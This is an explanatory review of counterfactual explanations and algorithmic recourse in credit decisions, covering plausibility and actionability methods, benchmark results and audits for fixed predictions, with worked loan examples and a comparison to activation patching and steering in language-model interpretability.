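# Plausible Counterfactuals: Findings from Algorithmic Recourse and Their Use in Auditing Language Models

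## Counterfactual explanations, recourse and edited activations

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision is an altered input, usually close to the original, for which the model gives a different, specified output. For example, if a bank's software rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 a year but would have accepted the same applicant with an income of £45,000, the higher income is the explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives this example and brought the idea into machine learning and the debate on data protection law. Algorithmic recourse, a practical use of such explanations, is the set of changes a person could make to reverse an unfavourable automated decision.

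Researchers who study the internals of language models use a related procedure. They change some of a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, then let the computation continue and compare the result with an unaltered run. Recourse researchers have studied for nearly a decade how altered inputs can mislead, but it is less clear how much of what they found applies to altered activations.

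### The proposal of 2017 and its legal setting

Wachter and colleagues wrote for both lawyers and engineers. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was about to take effect, and scholars disagreed over whether it contained a "right to explanation". Article 22 protects people, with exceptions, from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person may still ask for human intervention, state a view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only Recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding preamble, mentions an explanation of a decision.

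Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR created no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. They also doubted that anyone could explain the workings of a network with millions of parameters to a layperson, and companies had trade secrets to protect. A counterfactual avoids both problems because it shows how the output depends on external facts without revealing the model's internal workings. They recommended that organisations provide one on request for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not the law required it.

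The courts have since read the regulation more generously. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives such a customer "a genuine right to an explanation". Handing over a complex formula would not satisfy that right, but the Austrian court could find it enough to tell the customer how far a variation in her data would have changed the result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. The EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions based on certain high-risk systems. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, as Leaseurope, the European federation of leasing associations, notes. The requirements for such systems apply from 2 December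 2027, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026).

### The objective

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues turned the usual training procedure around. In training, an engineer holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights until the outputs fit. Here the weights stay fixed and a search adjusts the data. Write x for the original case, x′ for a candidate counterfactual, f for the model and y′ for the desired output. The search looks for the x′ that minimises

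λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The squared difference penalizes missing the desired output, d is the distance from the original, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to distance. The formula includes the two most basic requirements in the field, validity and proximity. A counterfactual is valid if the model gives it the desired output, and its proximity is how little it differs from the original under a stated distance. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, reviewed 39 papers on such methods and wrote several later requirements as additions to this formula. Two of these, actionability and plausibility, recur throughout the literature. Actionability is whether the person concerned can bring the change about, and plausibility is how well the counterfactual fits the distribution of real cases.

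In practice, the programmer solves for x′, raises λ, and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. This search can get stuck in a poor local solution, so Wachter and colleagues started it from several random points and kept the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

For the distance they suggested adding up the absolute changes in all features, after dividing each change by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

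d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) of income is the median distance between each person's income and the median income. Dividing each feature's change by that feature's MAD gives less weight to changes in features that vary widely across the population and more to changes in features that hardly vary. A few extreme cases do not distort this scale as they would a standard deviation. Summing the absolute values of the scaled changes also tends to produce sparse counterfactuals, which leave most features unchanged and are easier for people to follow.

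The choice of distance measure matters a good deal, as their own test showed. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. They then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search proposed fractional and negative values for race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. After they forced race to one of the two codes, a student with a grade average of 2.7 got a counterfactual average of 8.4, and another student got −1.6. Grade averages have a much smaller range than test scores, so even an absurd change in them counted as small. With the MAD-scaled distance, the test score changed and the grade average did not in all five cases they printed. The counterfactuals for the two Black students raised their test scores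 and also changed their race to white.

### A loan example

In a simpler example, a bank scores applicants by adding their income to twice their savings, both in thousands, and approves anyone who scores at least 80. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 10 scores 60, so the bank refuses the loan.

Nearness can first be measured as straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The approved region begins at the line where income plus twice savings equals 80, and the shortest path from the applicant's point to that line meets it at a right angle. Moving along this path adds 2t to savings for every t added to income, which raises the score by t + 2(2t) = 5t. The applicant needs 20 more points, so t = 4. The nearest approved point is an income of 44 and savings of 18, at a distance of √(4² + 8²) = √80, or about 8.9.

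The penalty form of the objective approaches this point from below as λ grows. With squared Euclidean distance as d and λ = 1, the best t is 3.33 and the score is 76.7. With λ = 100, the score is 79.96. The bank would still refuse at both scores, so a careful programmer checks at the end that the counterfactual is valid.

A different distance gives different advice. If d is the plain sum of absolute changes, the smallest change that works is to raise savings alone, from 10 to 20. Suppose instead that d divides each change by the feature's MAD across the bank's customers, which is 20 for income and 5 for savings. Each extra point of score then adds 1/20 to d if it comes from income and 1/10 if it comes from savings, so the closest counterfactual raises income alone, to 60. All three answers score exactly 80, so the model gives no basis for choosing between them.

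### Four uses

Many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, which Huang and Grote (2026) call the "Rashomon problem" in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. Which of them are useful depends on what the recipient wants to do with them.

Someone may only want to understand the decision. In *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), a homeowner called Mario is refused a renovation loan and asks what led to the refusal. The answer has to be true of the model, but it doesn't have to be something he can act on. Wachter and colleagues borrowed their justification from the philosophy of knowledge, where q explains a person's belief in p if the person would stop believing p if q were false. If I trust someone because she is a Capricorn, her star sign explains my trust, though it has no bearing on her character. Similarly, a counterfactual describes the model, not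 who repays loans. Verma and colleagues are more cautious, writing that counterfactuals do not explicitly answer the "why" of a decision. They have a point, because an applicant who hears that an income of 60 would have sufficed learns that income matters but nothing about savings, which count double.

Mario also asks what he should do now. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) separates explanations, which contrast the actual case with an approved one, from recommendations, which are sets of actions. A recommendation implies an explanation, but not the reverse, because recommending actions requires further assumptions about how one change in a person's life causes others. A recommendation must also still be valid once the person has carried it out. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old applicant who must save another $10,000 and can save $5,000 a year. She assumes that the counterfactual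 will still hold when she reapplies at 34, but it may not, and the bank may have replaced the model by then.

Huang and Grote describe recourse as cooperative and forward-looking, since the applicant accepts the refusal and works towards a better result next time, whereas a person who contests a decision looks back at it and suspects an error. Sometimes the error is in the data. If the loan applicant had savings of 20 but the bank recorded 10, a counterfactual that mentions savings shows her which record to check. Sometimes the model depends on something it should not. In one of Huang and Grote's cases, a rejected job applicant, Kenji, would have succeeded if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The extra year may be the smaller change by the developer's measure, but the counterfactual about race gives him grounds for complaint. Huang and Grote add that a full check has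 to cover combinations of attributes, since being white or being a man might make no difference separately but change the decision together. Ten such yes-or-no attributes make 1,023 combinations.

An auditor wants to understand the model as a whole. Wachter and colleagues proposed "auditing APIs", which would let outsiders request counterfactuals in quantity, but they were cautious about what these would prove. A counterfactual that changes a student's race shows that the student's treatment depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't rule this out, because each counterfactual reveals only some of the dependencies. Wachter and colleagues expected large-scale statistics to be better evidence of systematic bias. Most available tools also have a different purpose. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) notes that three well-known ones focus on recourse, not fairness auditing.

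So a constraint that suits one use of counterfactuals can undermine another. Advice should not suggest a change of race, but ruling out such changes for the law students would remove the counterfactuals that reveal their unequal treatment.

### Activations and three ways to edit them

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe this computation in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In every layer, an attention block gathers information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately, and the model adds both results to a running total. After the last layer, it converts the total into probabilities. An activation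 is the vector the model computes at a given layer while processing an input.

In an internal intervention, researchers change an activation while the model runs and observe how the output changes. Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose a component produces only two, and that on a certain prompt they are (2, −1).

Ablation removes the component's contribution. The researcher runs the model once, then runs it again on the same prompt, replacing (2, −1) with (0, 0) or with the component's average over many other prompts. The later layers compute as usual from the altered value. If the probability of the original answer falls sharply, the component mattered to that answer. If the probability barely changes, the component may still have mattered, since Ferrando and colleagues report that later components sometimes compensate for the loss.

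Activation patching needs two prompts, say one to which the model answers "France" and one to which it answers "Italy". The researcher runs the "France" prompt and records the component's activation, perhaps (1, 4). During a run on the "Italy" prompt, the researcher replaces (2, −1) with (1, 4) and lets the run finish. In the primer's illustration, patching the output of one feed-forward block flips the answer from "Italy" to "France", which suggests that the block carries information that decides between the two countries. The copying can also go the other way, from an intact run into a corrupted one, to find out which activation restores the right answer. (Ferrando and colleagues use the term patching more broadly, so that it includes ablation.)

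Adding a steering vector relies on the hypothesis that models represent a property of the text, such as positive or negative tone, as a direction in activation space. One way to find the direction is to subtract the average activation on negative sentences from the average on positive ones. The researcher then multiplies the result by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at some layer while the model generates text. With the direction (0, 1) and a strength of 3, the activation (2, −1) becomes (2, 2). Ferrando and colleagues summarise work in which subtracting a sentiment direction was enough to make a model produce text of the opposite sentiment.

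In these edits, as with the counterfactual loan applicant, someone constructs a state that did not occur and draws conclusions from the model's response to it. Nobody with an income of 44 and savings of 18 applied to the bank, and the prompt did not produce (2, 2). Even a patched activation, which a real prompt did produce, is placed among activations from another prompt. The parallel with recourse is an inference from the definitions, not a finding of the works cited, but the two literatures contain similar cautions. Wachter and colleagues, with adversarial examples in mind (inputs changed slightly so that a model errs), wrote that whether a counterfactual comes from a "possible world" matters at least as much as how close it is to the original. Ferrando and colleagues warn that replacing activations with zeros or noise can push a model away from the activations it produces on ordinary inputs,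 and so undermine conclusions about the component being studied.

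## Plausibility as closeness to real data

The search that Wachter and colleagues proposed has no term that keeps a counterfactual near real cases. Suppose that customers of the bank in the loan example save about a quarter of their income. The refused applicant, with an income of 40 and savings of 10, fits this pattern, but the nearest approved point, with an income of 44, has savings of 18, or 41% of income. If savings stay at a quarter of income, the score (income plus twice savings) is 1.5 times income and reaches 80 at an income of 53.3 and savings of 13.3. This point is 13.7 from the applicant in straight-line distance, about 50% farther than the nearest approved point, which is 8.9 away.

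Most people would call the point on the line more plausible, but plausibility has no clear definition, as Němeček, Pevný and Mareček (2024) observe in *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks*. Researchers have used the word for at least four quantities.

### Four measures

An estimated density, p̂, comes from a probability model of the training data. A method can require p̂(x′) to exceed a threshold, or report the negative log-likelihood, −log p̂(x′), which is lower for more plausible cases. Each extra unit makes a case about 2.7 times less likely. A simple model of this kind, kernel density estimation, puts a small bump K around each of the N training points and averages the bumps:

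p̂(x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ K(x′ − xᵢ).

In the loan example, suppose savings at each income follow a normal distribution with a mean of a quarter of that income and a standard deviation of 2. At an income of 44, the mean is 11, so savings of 18 are 7 above it, or 3.5 standard deviations. Savings of 18 are therefore about 450 times less likely than savings of 11, a difference of 6.1 in negative log-likelihood.

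The mean distance to the nearest training points needs no probability model. If z₁ to zₖ are the k training points closest to x′, it is

(1/k) Σⱼ ‖x′ − zⱼ‖.

The local outlier factor (LOF) allows for the fact that real cases lie closer together in some regions than in others. Write r(b) for the distance from a training point b to its own k-th nearest neighbour. The local density of a point a is then

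ℓ(a) = 1 / mean of max(r(b), ‖a − b‖) over the k training points b nearest to a,

and the LOF of x′ is the mean of ℓ(b)/ℓ(x′) over its k nearest training points. A value near 1 means that x′ has about as much company as its neighbours have, and a clearly larger value marks an outlier.

Membership in the training set D, written x′ ∈ D, is the strictest requirement. It admits only cases that someone has already recorded.

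To compare the measures, suppose the bank has five past customers on the usual line, with incomes of 44, 48, 52, 56 and 60 and savings of 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15.

| | Income 44, savings 18 | Income 53.3, savings 13.3 | Income 56, savings 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the applicant | 8.9 | 13.7 | 16.5 |
| Density, relative to usual savings at that income | 1/450 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean distance to the two nearest customers | 7.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
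| LOF with one neighbour | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| In the training set | no | no | yes |

Three measures agree in this simple case, and requiring membership increases the distance further. Real data are messier. Němeček and colleagues point out that the LOF changes with dataset size and that kernel density estimation works poorly with categorical features such as occupation.

### Searching a learned space of realistic cases

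One way to keep counterfactuals near real data is to search a space that contains mostly realistic cases. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks trained together on real cases. The encoder E compresses each case into a few latent numbers, and the decoder G rebuilds the case from them. For the loan data, a good decoder could turn a single latent number z into an income of z and savings of z/4. The applicant is at z = 40, and raising z to 53.3 produces the approved point on the usual line. No value of z produces an income of 44 with savings of 18.

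Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, built the method REVISE on this idea. REVISE starts at the applicant's encoding, E(x), and moves z step by step to reduce

loss(f(G(z)), approve) + λ · c(x, G(z)),

where the loss penalises a refusal and c is the distance between the original case and the decoded one. It stops when the model approves G(z). Joshi and colleagues first stated the problem with an explicit floor, p(x′) > γ, but the formula they actually minimise has no floor. It relies on the decoder to produce only likely cases, and no later step checks that it did.

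Joshi and colleagues' own results include an impossible counterfactual. For a credit card client who was predicted to default by a neural network, REVISE lowered the largest bill of the past six months from 2,240 to 1,549 but left the latest bill at about 2,060. As they note, the largest bill cannot be smaller than the latest one. The same counterfactual cut the client's latest payment from 80 to 0, an odd recommendation for avoiding default.

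What is realistic also depends on who is asking. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, imagine a 22-year-old without a college degree who is looking for credit. Paying card debt down from 5,000 to 3,500 and raising savings from 200 to 600 seems manageable. Raising monthly income from 2,500 to 10,000 does not, although some people in the data do earn that much. Their method, C-CHVAE, therefore separates the features that must stay fixed, xᵖ, from the free ones, and its VAE learns how the free features vary given the fixed ones. It then looks for the smallest latent change δ for which

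f(G(E(x) + δ), xᵖ) ≠ f(x).

Pawelczyk and colleagues measure closeness in the latent space, so nobody has to decide how far apart two occupations are. They call the resulting counterfactuals "faithful", meaning faithful to the data rather than to the model, and report that these were harder for people to attain.

Neither method guarantees a minimum likelihood. Training a VAE maximises only a lower bound on the likelihood of the data, and the search may miss the best counterfactual. The decoder also limits which inputs the search can reach, so it can hide flaws in the model being explained.

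### Paths and prototypes

A plausible counterfactual is of little use to an applicant who cannot reach it. In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with two approved points, both in dense regions of the data. A region with no data separates the applicant from the nearer point, while a chain of real cases leads to the farther one, so they argue for the farther one.

FACE makes every training point a node in a graph and links points that lie within a distance ε of each other. In its density-based version, with the weighting that they used in their tests, a link costs

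w(i, j) = −log p̂((xᵢ + xⱼ)/2) · ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖,

so long steps and steps through thinly populated regions are expensive. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the cheapest route to any training point that exceeds two thresholds, one for estimated density and one for the model's confidence. Users can delete links that make no sense, such as those between people of different sexes. In the loan example the route runs through the customers with incomes of 44, 48 and 52, all of whom score below 80, and ends at an income of 56 and savings of 14.

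FACE guarantees that the endpoint is a real record and that no step is longer than ε. It does not establish that anyone has followed the whole path, because the points along it are different people whom the bank recorded once each. It also checks density only at the middle of each link. A 2025 follow-up, *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning*, adds up the negative log-likelihood along the whole path, weighting each tiny segment by its length. The original evidence for FACE was thin. Poyiadzi and colleagues tried it on an artificial dataset and on images of handwritten digits, where it turned a zero into an eight through a series of real zeros.

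Also in 2019, Arnaud Van Looveren and Janis Klaise proposed a gentler pull towards real data. Their method takes the training cases of the target class whose encodings are nearest to the original, averages those encodings into a prototype, and adds a penalty to the search:

θ · ‖E(x′) − prototype‖².

If the encoder left the loan data unchanged, the prototype would be the average of the two approved customers, whose incomes are 56 and 60. It would have an income of 58 and savings of 14.5. The penalty pulls the search toward this prototype but sets no minimum density. It also assumes that real cases lie near the average, which may not be true.

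Hamer, Perello and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Steps to Success*, give the person a direction in place of a destination. Their method, StEP, sorts the training data into clusters and computes for each cluster

Σ (xᵢ − x) · α(‖xᵢ − x‖),

summing over the approved points xᵢ in it. The function α gives nearby points more weight. The person moves some way, reports back and receives new directions until the model approves. In their illustration, the shortest way to approval for one loan applicant is to lower her credit score and slightly raise her bank balance, which takes her away from the customers the bank approves. Hamer and colleagues prove that theirs is the only formula that satisfies six conditions, among them that the model's behaviour away from the training points must not affect the advice. That condition is sensible only if the training points cover the people who will ask.

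### Explicit likelihoods

Since 2024, several methods have used probability models that can compute the likelihood of any case exactly. One such model is the sum-product network, a type of probabilistic circuit. It starts with a simple distribution, such as a histogram, for each feature. Product nodes multiply the distributions of separate groups of features, and sum nodes take weighted averages of alternative distributions. For example, a sum node might average one product that describes employees and another that describes pensioners.

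Němeček and colleagues built one into their method LiCE, which minimises

d(x, x′) − α · log p̂(x′),

with d the MAD-scaled distance. LiCE can also require log p̂(x′) to reach a set level, for which they used the median of the training data. They write the model, the network and all other requirements as constraints for a mixed-integer solver, software that can certify that no better solution exists. To do so they replace the weighted average at each sum node by its largest term. This can only understate the likelihood, so a counterfactual that reaches the required level in the solver also reaches it in the network.

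In tests by Němeček and colleagues, the trade-offs of requiring more likely counterfactuals varied by dataset. On the Give Me Some Credit data, requiring the median likelihood lowered the mean negative log-likelihood from 27.9 to 18.3, compared with the same solver without the requirement. But the mean distance rose from 5.9 to 11.0, the number of changed features rose from 2.1 to 4.4, and the solver found a counterfactual within two minutes for only 60% of cases instead of all of them. On the German Credit data, the negative log-likelihood fell from 43.6 to 29.9 while the distance stayed at 4.4. Some people may not want to give up closeness for plausibility, since Němeček and colleagues cite research in which users preferred close counterfactuals to plausible ones.

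The solver's certificate applies only to the network's likelihoods, which can differ from the true probabilities in the population. To test how well they match, Němeček and colleagues generated data from eight known distributions and compared the network's log-likelihoods with the true log-probabilities. The correlation was 0.996 for a distribution with four variables and 0.793 for one with 223. For a distribution with 76 variables, LiCE's counterfactuals ranked poorly by true probability among the cases that every compared method could solve. The researchers suspect that 10,000 training examples were too few.

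Two methods from 2026 start from the distribution of favourable cases, p⁺. One of them, *PAR* (Sabu, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026), looks for the likeliest case under p⁺ that the model approves and that respects limits on what may change. It trains a neural network to propose an answer directly, which is much faster than solving each case from scratch. With a short local search afterwards, PAR took about 1.3 seconds on the Give Me Some Credit data, against 122.5 for LiCE, and found valid counterfactuals for more than 98% of people on each of three datasets. To do so it gave up closeness, with a mean distance of 6.4 on the Adult census data, compared with 1.7 for LiCE. PAR's likelihoods, which also look better, can't be compared with LiCE's because they come from a different density model, fitted to features that PAR first sorts into bins.

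To separate plausibility from validity, Sabu and colleagues trained a version of PAR that aimed for likely cases but had no training term for changing the decision. Its counterfactuals were still valid 87% of the time on the Adult data, but only 18% of the time on Give Me Some Credit and 5% on German Credit. A model can therefore still reject a counterfactual that resembles the people it accepts.

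Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, replace the single answer with a whole distribution:

p̃(x′ | x) ∝ p⁺(x′) · exp(−δ‖x′ − x‖₁ − ν‖x′ − x‖₀).

The first norm adds up the sizes of the changes, and the second counts the changed features. Suppose that under p⁺, a profile with income 56 and savings 14 is 100 times as likely as one with income 44 and savings 18. The changes add up to 20 for the first profile and 12 for the second. Both profiles change two features, so ν doesn't affect the comparison. The first profile is still 45 times as likely as the second at δ = 0.1, but at δ = 1 the second is 30 times as likely as the first. Whoever sets δ therefore decides how much plausibility a person gives up for smaller changes.

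If p⁺ is a probabilistic circuit, the new distribution is one too, because the exponent is a sum of one term per feature and each term can be absorbed into that feature's histogram. The method needs no retraining and no approximation beyond p⁺ itself. It can rule out changes to fixed features exactly, but it has to draw samples and discard those that the model rejects. It kept about 18% of its samples on the Adult and German Credit data and 71% on Give Me Some Credit, which was enough to give every person tested at least one usable answer. On Adult it offered about 2.5 distinct strategies per person, while LiCE's ten answers amounted to one strategy. Its mean negative log-likelihood was better than LiCE's on the two credit datasets and worse on Adult (14.2 against 12.1), though the same circuit generated its samples and scored the answers.

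Comparisons between these papers need care. On Give Me Some Credit, LiCE succeeds for 60% of people in its own paper, 6% in the PAR paper and 100% in the paper on recourse distributions.

### A common benchmark

Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *Recourse Bench*, ran 27 recourse methods in one framework. They used four datasets (Adult, the COMPAS records on reoffending, Boston house prices and a credit default dataset) and four kinds of model: a linear model, a neural network, a random forest and a Bayesian neural network. Each run covered up to 50 people with unfavourable predictions. Their measure of plausibility is the mean distance to the five nearest training points. The benchmark leaves out the prototype method, StEP, LiCE, PAR and tractable recourse distributions, but it includes REVISE, C-CHVAE and FACE, along with two others that aim at realism: CFVAE, which is based on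 a VAE, and PROPLACE, which searches the region spanned by a person's nearest suitable neighbours. These are the results on the credit data with the neural network:

| Method | Valid | Features changed | Distance from the original | Mean distance to five nearest training points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| REVISE | 58% | 9.0 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| C-CHVAE | 100% | 11.9 | 2.11 | 0.90 |
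| FACE | 90% | 6.4 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| PROPLACE | 100% | 6.2 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| CFVAE | 100% | 11.9 | 2.00 | 0.04 |

REVISE and C-CHVAE were designed to stay near real data, but they ended up further from it than the 2017 method, which was not, on all four datasets and with both the linear model and the neural network. CFVAE did very well on the credit and COMPAS data and badly on the other two datasets. PROPLACE was the most consistent, beating the 2017 method in six of the eight comparisons, but on Adult with the neural network it moved people about ten times as far. FACE beat the 2017 method in three of the four comparisons for which the benchmark gives a result, and it produced nothing on Adult.

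The measure probably explains part of this. A method that barely changes a real person's data leaves that person among the same neighbours, so it scores well even if all of those neighbours were refused. Settings also matter. Ahmed and colleagues mostly kept each method's published settings and did not tune them to the data. Over four random samples of COMPAS, the mean distance for C-CHVAE was 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.34.

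The ranking of methods can change with the measure. Němeček and colleagues scored counterfactuals on Give Me Some Credit by likelihood, with lower scores meaning more likely. C-CHVAE had a mean score of 25.6 and FACE about 29, even though FACE returns only real records. The team's own solver, run without any plausibility requirement, scored 27.9, helped by picking the likeliest of up to ten answers.

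Ahmed and colleagues also tried to reproduce each paper's reported numbers, counting a result as reproduced if it came within 15% of the original. They reproduced 18 of 20 numbers for PROPLACE and all 32 for CFVAE. The claims for REVISE, C-CHVAE and FACE are only partly verified. No original code or data were available for REVISE or FACE, so they tested the mechanisms on small artificial examples. REVISE ended exactly on the surface where the data lay, while a direct search ended 0.34 away from it. This confirms that the idea works under ideal conditions, but the benchmark suggests it may work much less well on real data. The original C-CHVAE code ran, but they had no exact published figures to compare its results with.

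### Rare people, mixed groups and missing histories

Suppose a sixth customer has an income of 44 and savings of 18. The nearest counterfactual is now in the training set, so it passes the membership test. Its LOF with one neighbour drops to 1.0, the value for an ordinary case, and its mean distance to the two nearest customers halves to 3.5. A bell curve fitted to thousands of customers would hardly change, and the profile would still be about 450 times less likely than usual under it. The profile of a real customer is therefore plausible by membership and LOF, doubtful by mean distance and implausible by the bell curve.

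Density thresholds are hard on unusual applicants. A threshold at the median of the training data, as in LiCE, excludes about half of the real people in those data, so an unusual applicant may have to become typical as well as creditworthy. Němeček and colleagues also removed about 5.5% of the records in Give Me Some Credit before fitting anything, to avoid numerical problems from extreme values such as a monthly income of 50,000 or more. They tested a milder rule, under which a counterfactual must be at least as likely as the applicant or the median, whichever is lower. This seems fairer to unusual applicants, and on the same data it shortened the mean distance from 11.0 to 9.9. In FACE, someone with no neighbour within ε has no links and so no route.

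A dense region can also be the wrong target for an applicant. Suppose half of the bank's approved customers are employees with incomes near 52 and savings near 14, and half are pensioners with incomes near 36 and savings near 22. Both groups are 12.6 from our applicant, who is 25 and employed. A method that uses only distance and pooled density could as easily recommend that she lower her income and more than double her savings. Conditioning on age or employment, as C-CHVAE can, removes the pensioners from her options, provided the data record those features and contain enough people like her. Averaging the groups is worse than choosing the wrong one, because the mean, an income of 44 and savings of 18, is the point that plausibility was supposed to rule out. Hamer and colleagues split the data into clusters for this reason, after finding that a single direction computed from all approved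 points could lead away from the data.

The hardest case is people whom the data leave out. Suppose the bank never lent to anyone from a certain district, although its present scoring rule ignores where applicants live. The rule would approve a resident with an income of 53.3 and savings of 13.3. But if FACE links only people from the same district, it can't offer a resident any path to approval, because the data contain no approved resident. Poyiadzi and colleagues doubt that a counterfactual is feasible when the data contain no precedent for it, and Joshi and colleagues see an advantage in data that reflect which changes are out of reach for people like the client. Here, however, the precedent is missing only because of the bank's past refusals. The problem is worst for methods that learn only from favourable cases. In a tractable recourse distribution, a profile with zero probability under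 p⁺ keeps zero probability at every setting of δ and ν, however close it is to the person seeking recourse.

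## Actionability and causation

In the loan example, the refused applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 10 (both in thousands). An income of 53.3 and savings of 13.3 fit the pattern of the bank's past customers, so someone could have that profile. The applicant needs to know whether she could reach it herself. The bank also has to consider whether the change would make her more likely to repay or would only raise her score.

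The three questions can have different answers. Some customers have held an account for 20 years, but a 25-year-old newcomer can't become one of them through effort. If the applicant borrows 10 from her brother for the week when the bank checks her account, she reaches the required score of 80 but is no more likely to repay.

### Permitted changes

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned the question of what a person can change into a search with explicit rules. Age is immutable in their scheme. A doctorate is conditionally immutable, because people can gain one but not lose it. Marital status can change, but they do not think advice should touch it. For a person x, such rules define a set A(x) of permitted actions, each of which lists the amounts to add to her features. The method looks for the action a that minimises

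cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x).

For a linear model, approval is a single inequality requiring the weighted changes to at least make up the shortfall in the score. The method allows a grid of values for each feature and gives every value a yes-or-no variable. The result is an integer program, and a solver of the kind LiCE later used will either find the easiest action or prove that none exists. In tests, this took less than a tenth of a second per person. Earlier methods could not prove that no action exists. The search that Wachter and colleagues proposed, for example, can miss an action that does exist.

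Suppose the loan applicant can raise her income by at most 5 and her savings by at most 6. Her score can then rise by at most 5 + 2 × 6 = 17, but she needs 20, so the solver would report that she has no recourse. Because this result depends on the two limits, Ustun and colleagues advise setting limits loosely and checking the cost, which will be high if recourse requires drastic changes. For audits, they measure cost as the largest percentile shift in any feature. A cost of 0.25 means that every successful action moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles.

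Ustun and colleagues audited models trained on the records of 30,000 credit card clients. Making the models use fewer features hardly affected their test error, but it left fewer people with recourse and nearly doubled the median cost of recourse, from 0.20 to 0.39. The obstacle was a feature recording whether a client had ever defaulted on a loan, which a client cannot change. They suggest recording only recent defaults instead, so that a default stops counting after enough time has passed. In a second audit, on the Give Me Some Credit data, they trained one model on everyone and another only on people aged 35 and over. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.14 under the first and 0.66 under the second, although both approved the same share of applicants.

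### People whom no action helps

*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) extended such proofs to models of any kind. It calls a prediction fixed if no permitted action changes it. In its invented example, a lender knows only whether people have applied before and whether they are 60 or older, and both features can only change from no to yes. Of the 42 people with a yes for both, 27 would not repay, so the most accurate model refuses all 42. The other 15 would repay but can do nothing to get a loan.

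To test for fixed predictions, Kothari and colleagues list everything a person could become, the reachable set

R(x) = {x + a : a ∈ A(x)},

and query the model on every member. If the model refuses them all, the prediction is fixed. An auditor needs no access to the model's workings and can reuse the same sets for other models. The sets grow exponentially with the number of features, so the method builds them separately for groups of features that can change independently. It can prove that a prediction is fixed only if all features take discrete values.

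The rules can link features. If an account becomes two years older, for example, so does its holder. Kothari and colleagues used only rules that apply to everybody, such as physical limits and a ban on changing protected attributes. They tested logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees, XGBoost and random forests. These are the shares of refused people whose refusal was fixed:

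| Data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home equity credit) | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German Credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

No type of model reliably avoids giving people refusals they cannot change, since random forests did worst on two datasets and by far the best on the third. On HELOC, the random forest and XGBoost were about equally accurate, so a lender could have spared many people such a refusal, with little or no loss of accuracy, by choosing the model that produced fewer of them.

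Simpler rules hid the problem. When the method of Ustun and colleagues enforced only whole-number values and limits on the direction of change, it seemed to find recourse for about 99% of refused people on HELOC with logistic regression. With XGBoost on the same data, DiCE, a popular tool that generates several different counterfactuals per person, gave 42.1% of refused people advice that broke a rule and gave 42.7% no advice, although about half of the latter had recourse. Only about 15% received advice they could follow. Kothari and colleagues add that methods searching only among recorded cases can also miss available actions. This applies to FACE, whose paths run through real records.

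The true shares of people without recourse are probably higher than those in the table, because individuals face obstacles that no general rule covers. An audit of this kind can show that a model shuts people out, but it can't show that a model is safe. The exclusion also perpetuates itself, since lenders learn only whether the people they approve repay. (In content moderation a fixed prediction may be desirable, because it stops people from disguising forbidden material.)

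### What happened to the same people later

Rules of this kind rule out the impossible but do not tell us which of the remaining changes people actually make. For that, researchers need to observe the same people more than once. Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, call a counterfactual plausible if it respects the constraints of reality, and achievable if the particular person can attain it. They measure plausibility by comparing changes, where the density-based measures compare profiles. If Dᵢ is the change in person i between two observations, the longitudinal distance of a counterfactual x′ is

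(1/s) Σ ‖(x′ − x) − Dᵢ‖,

summed over the s recorded changes most similar to the proposed one.

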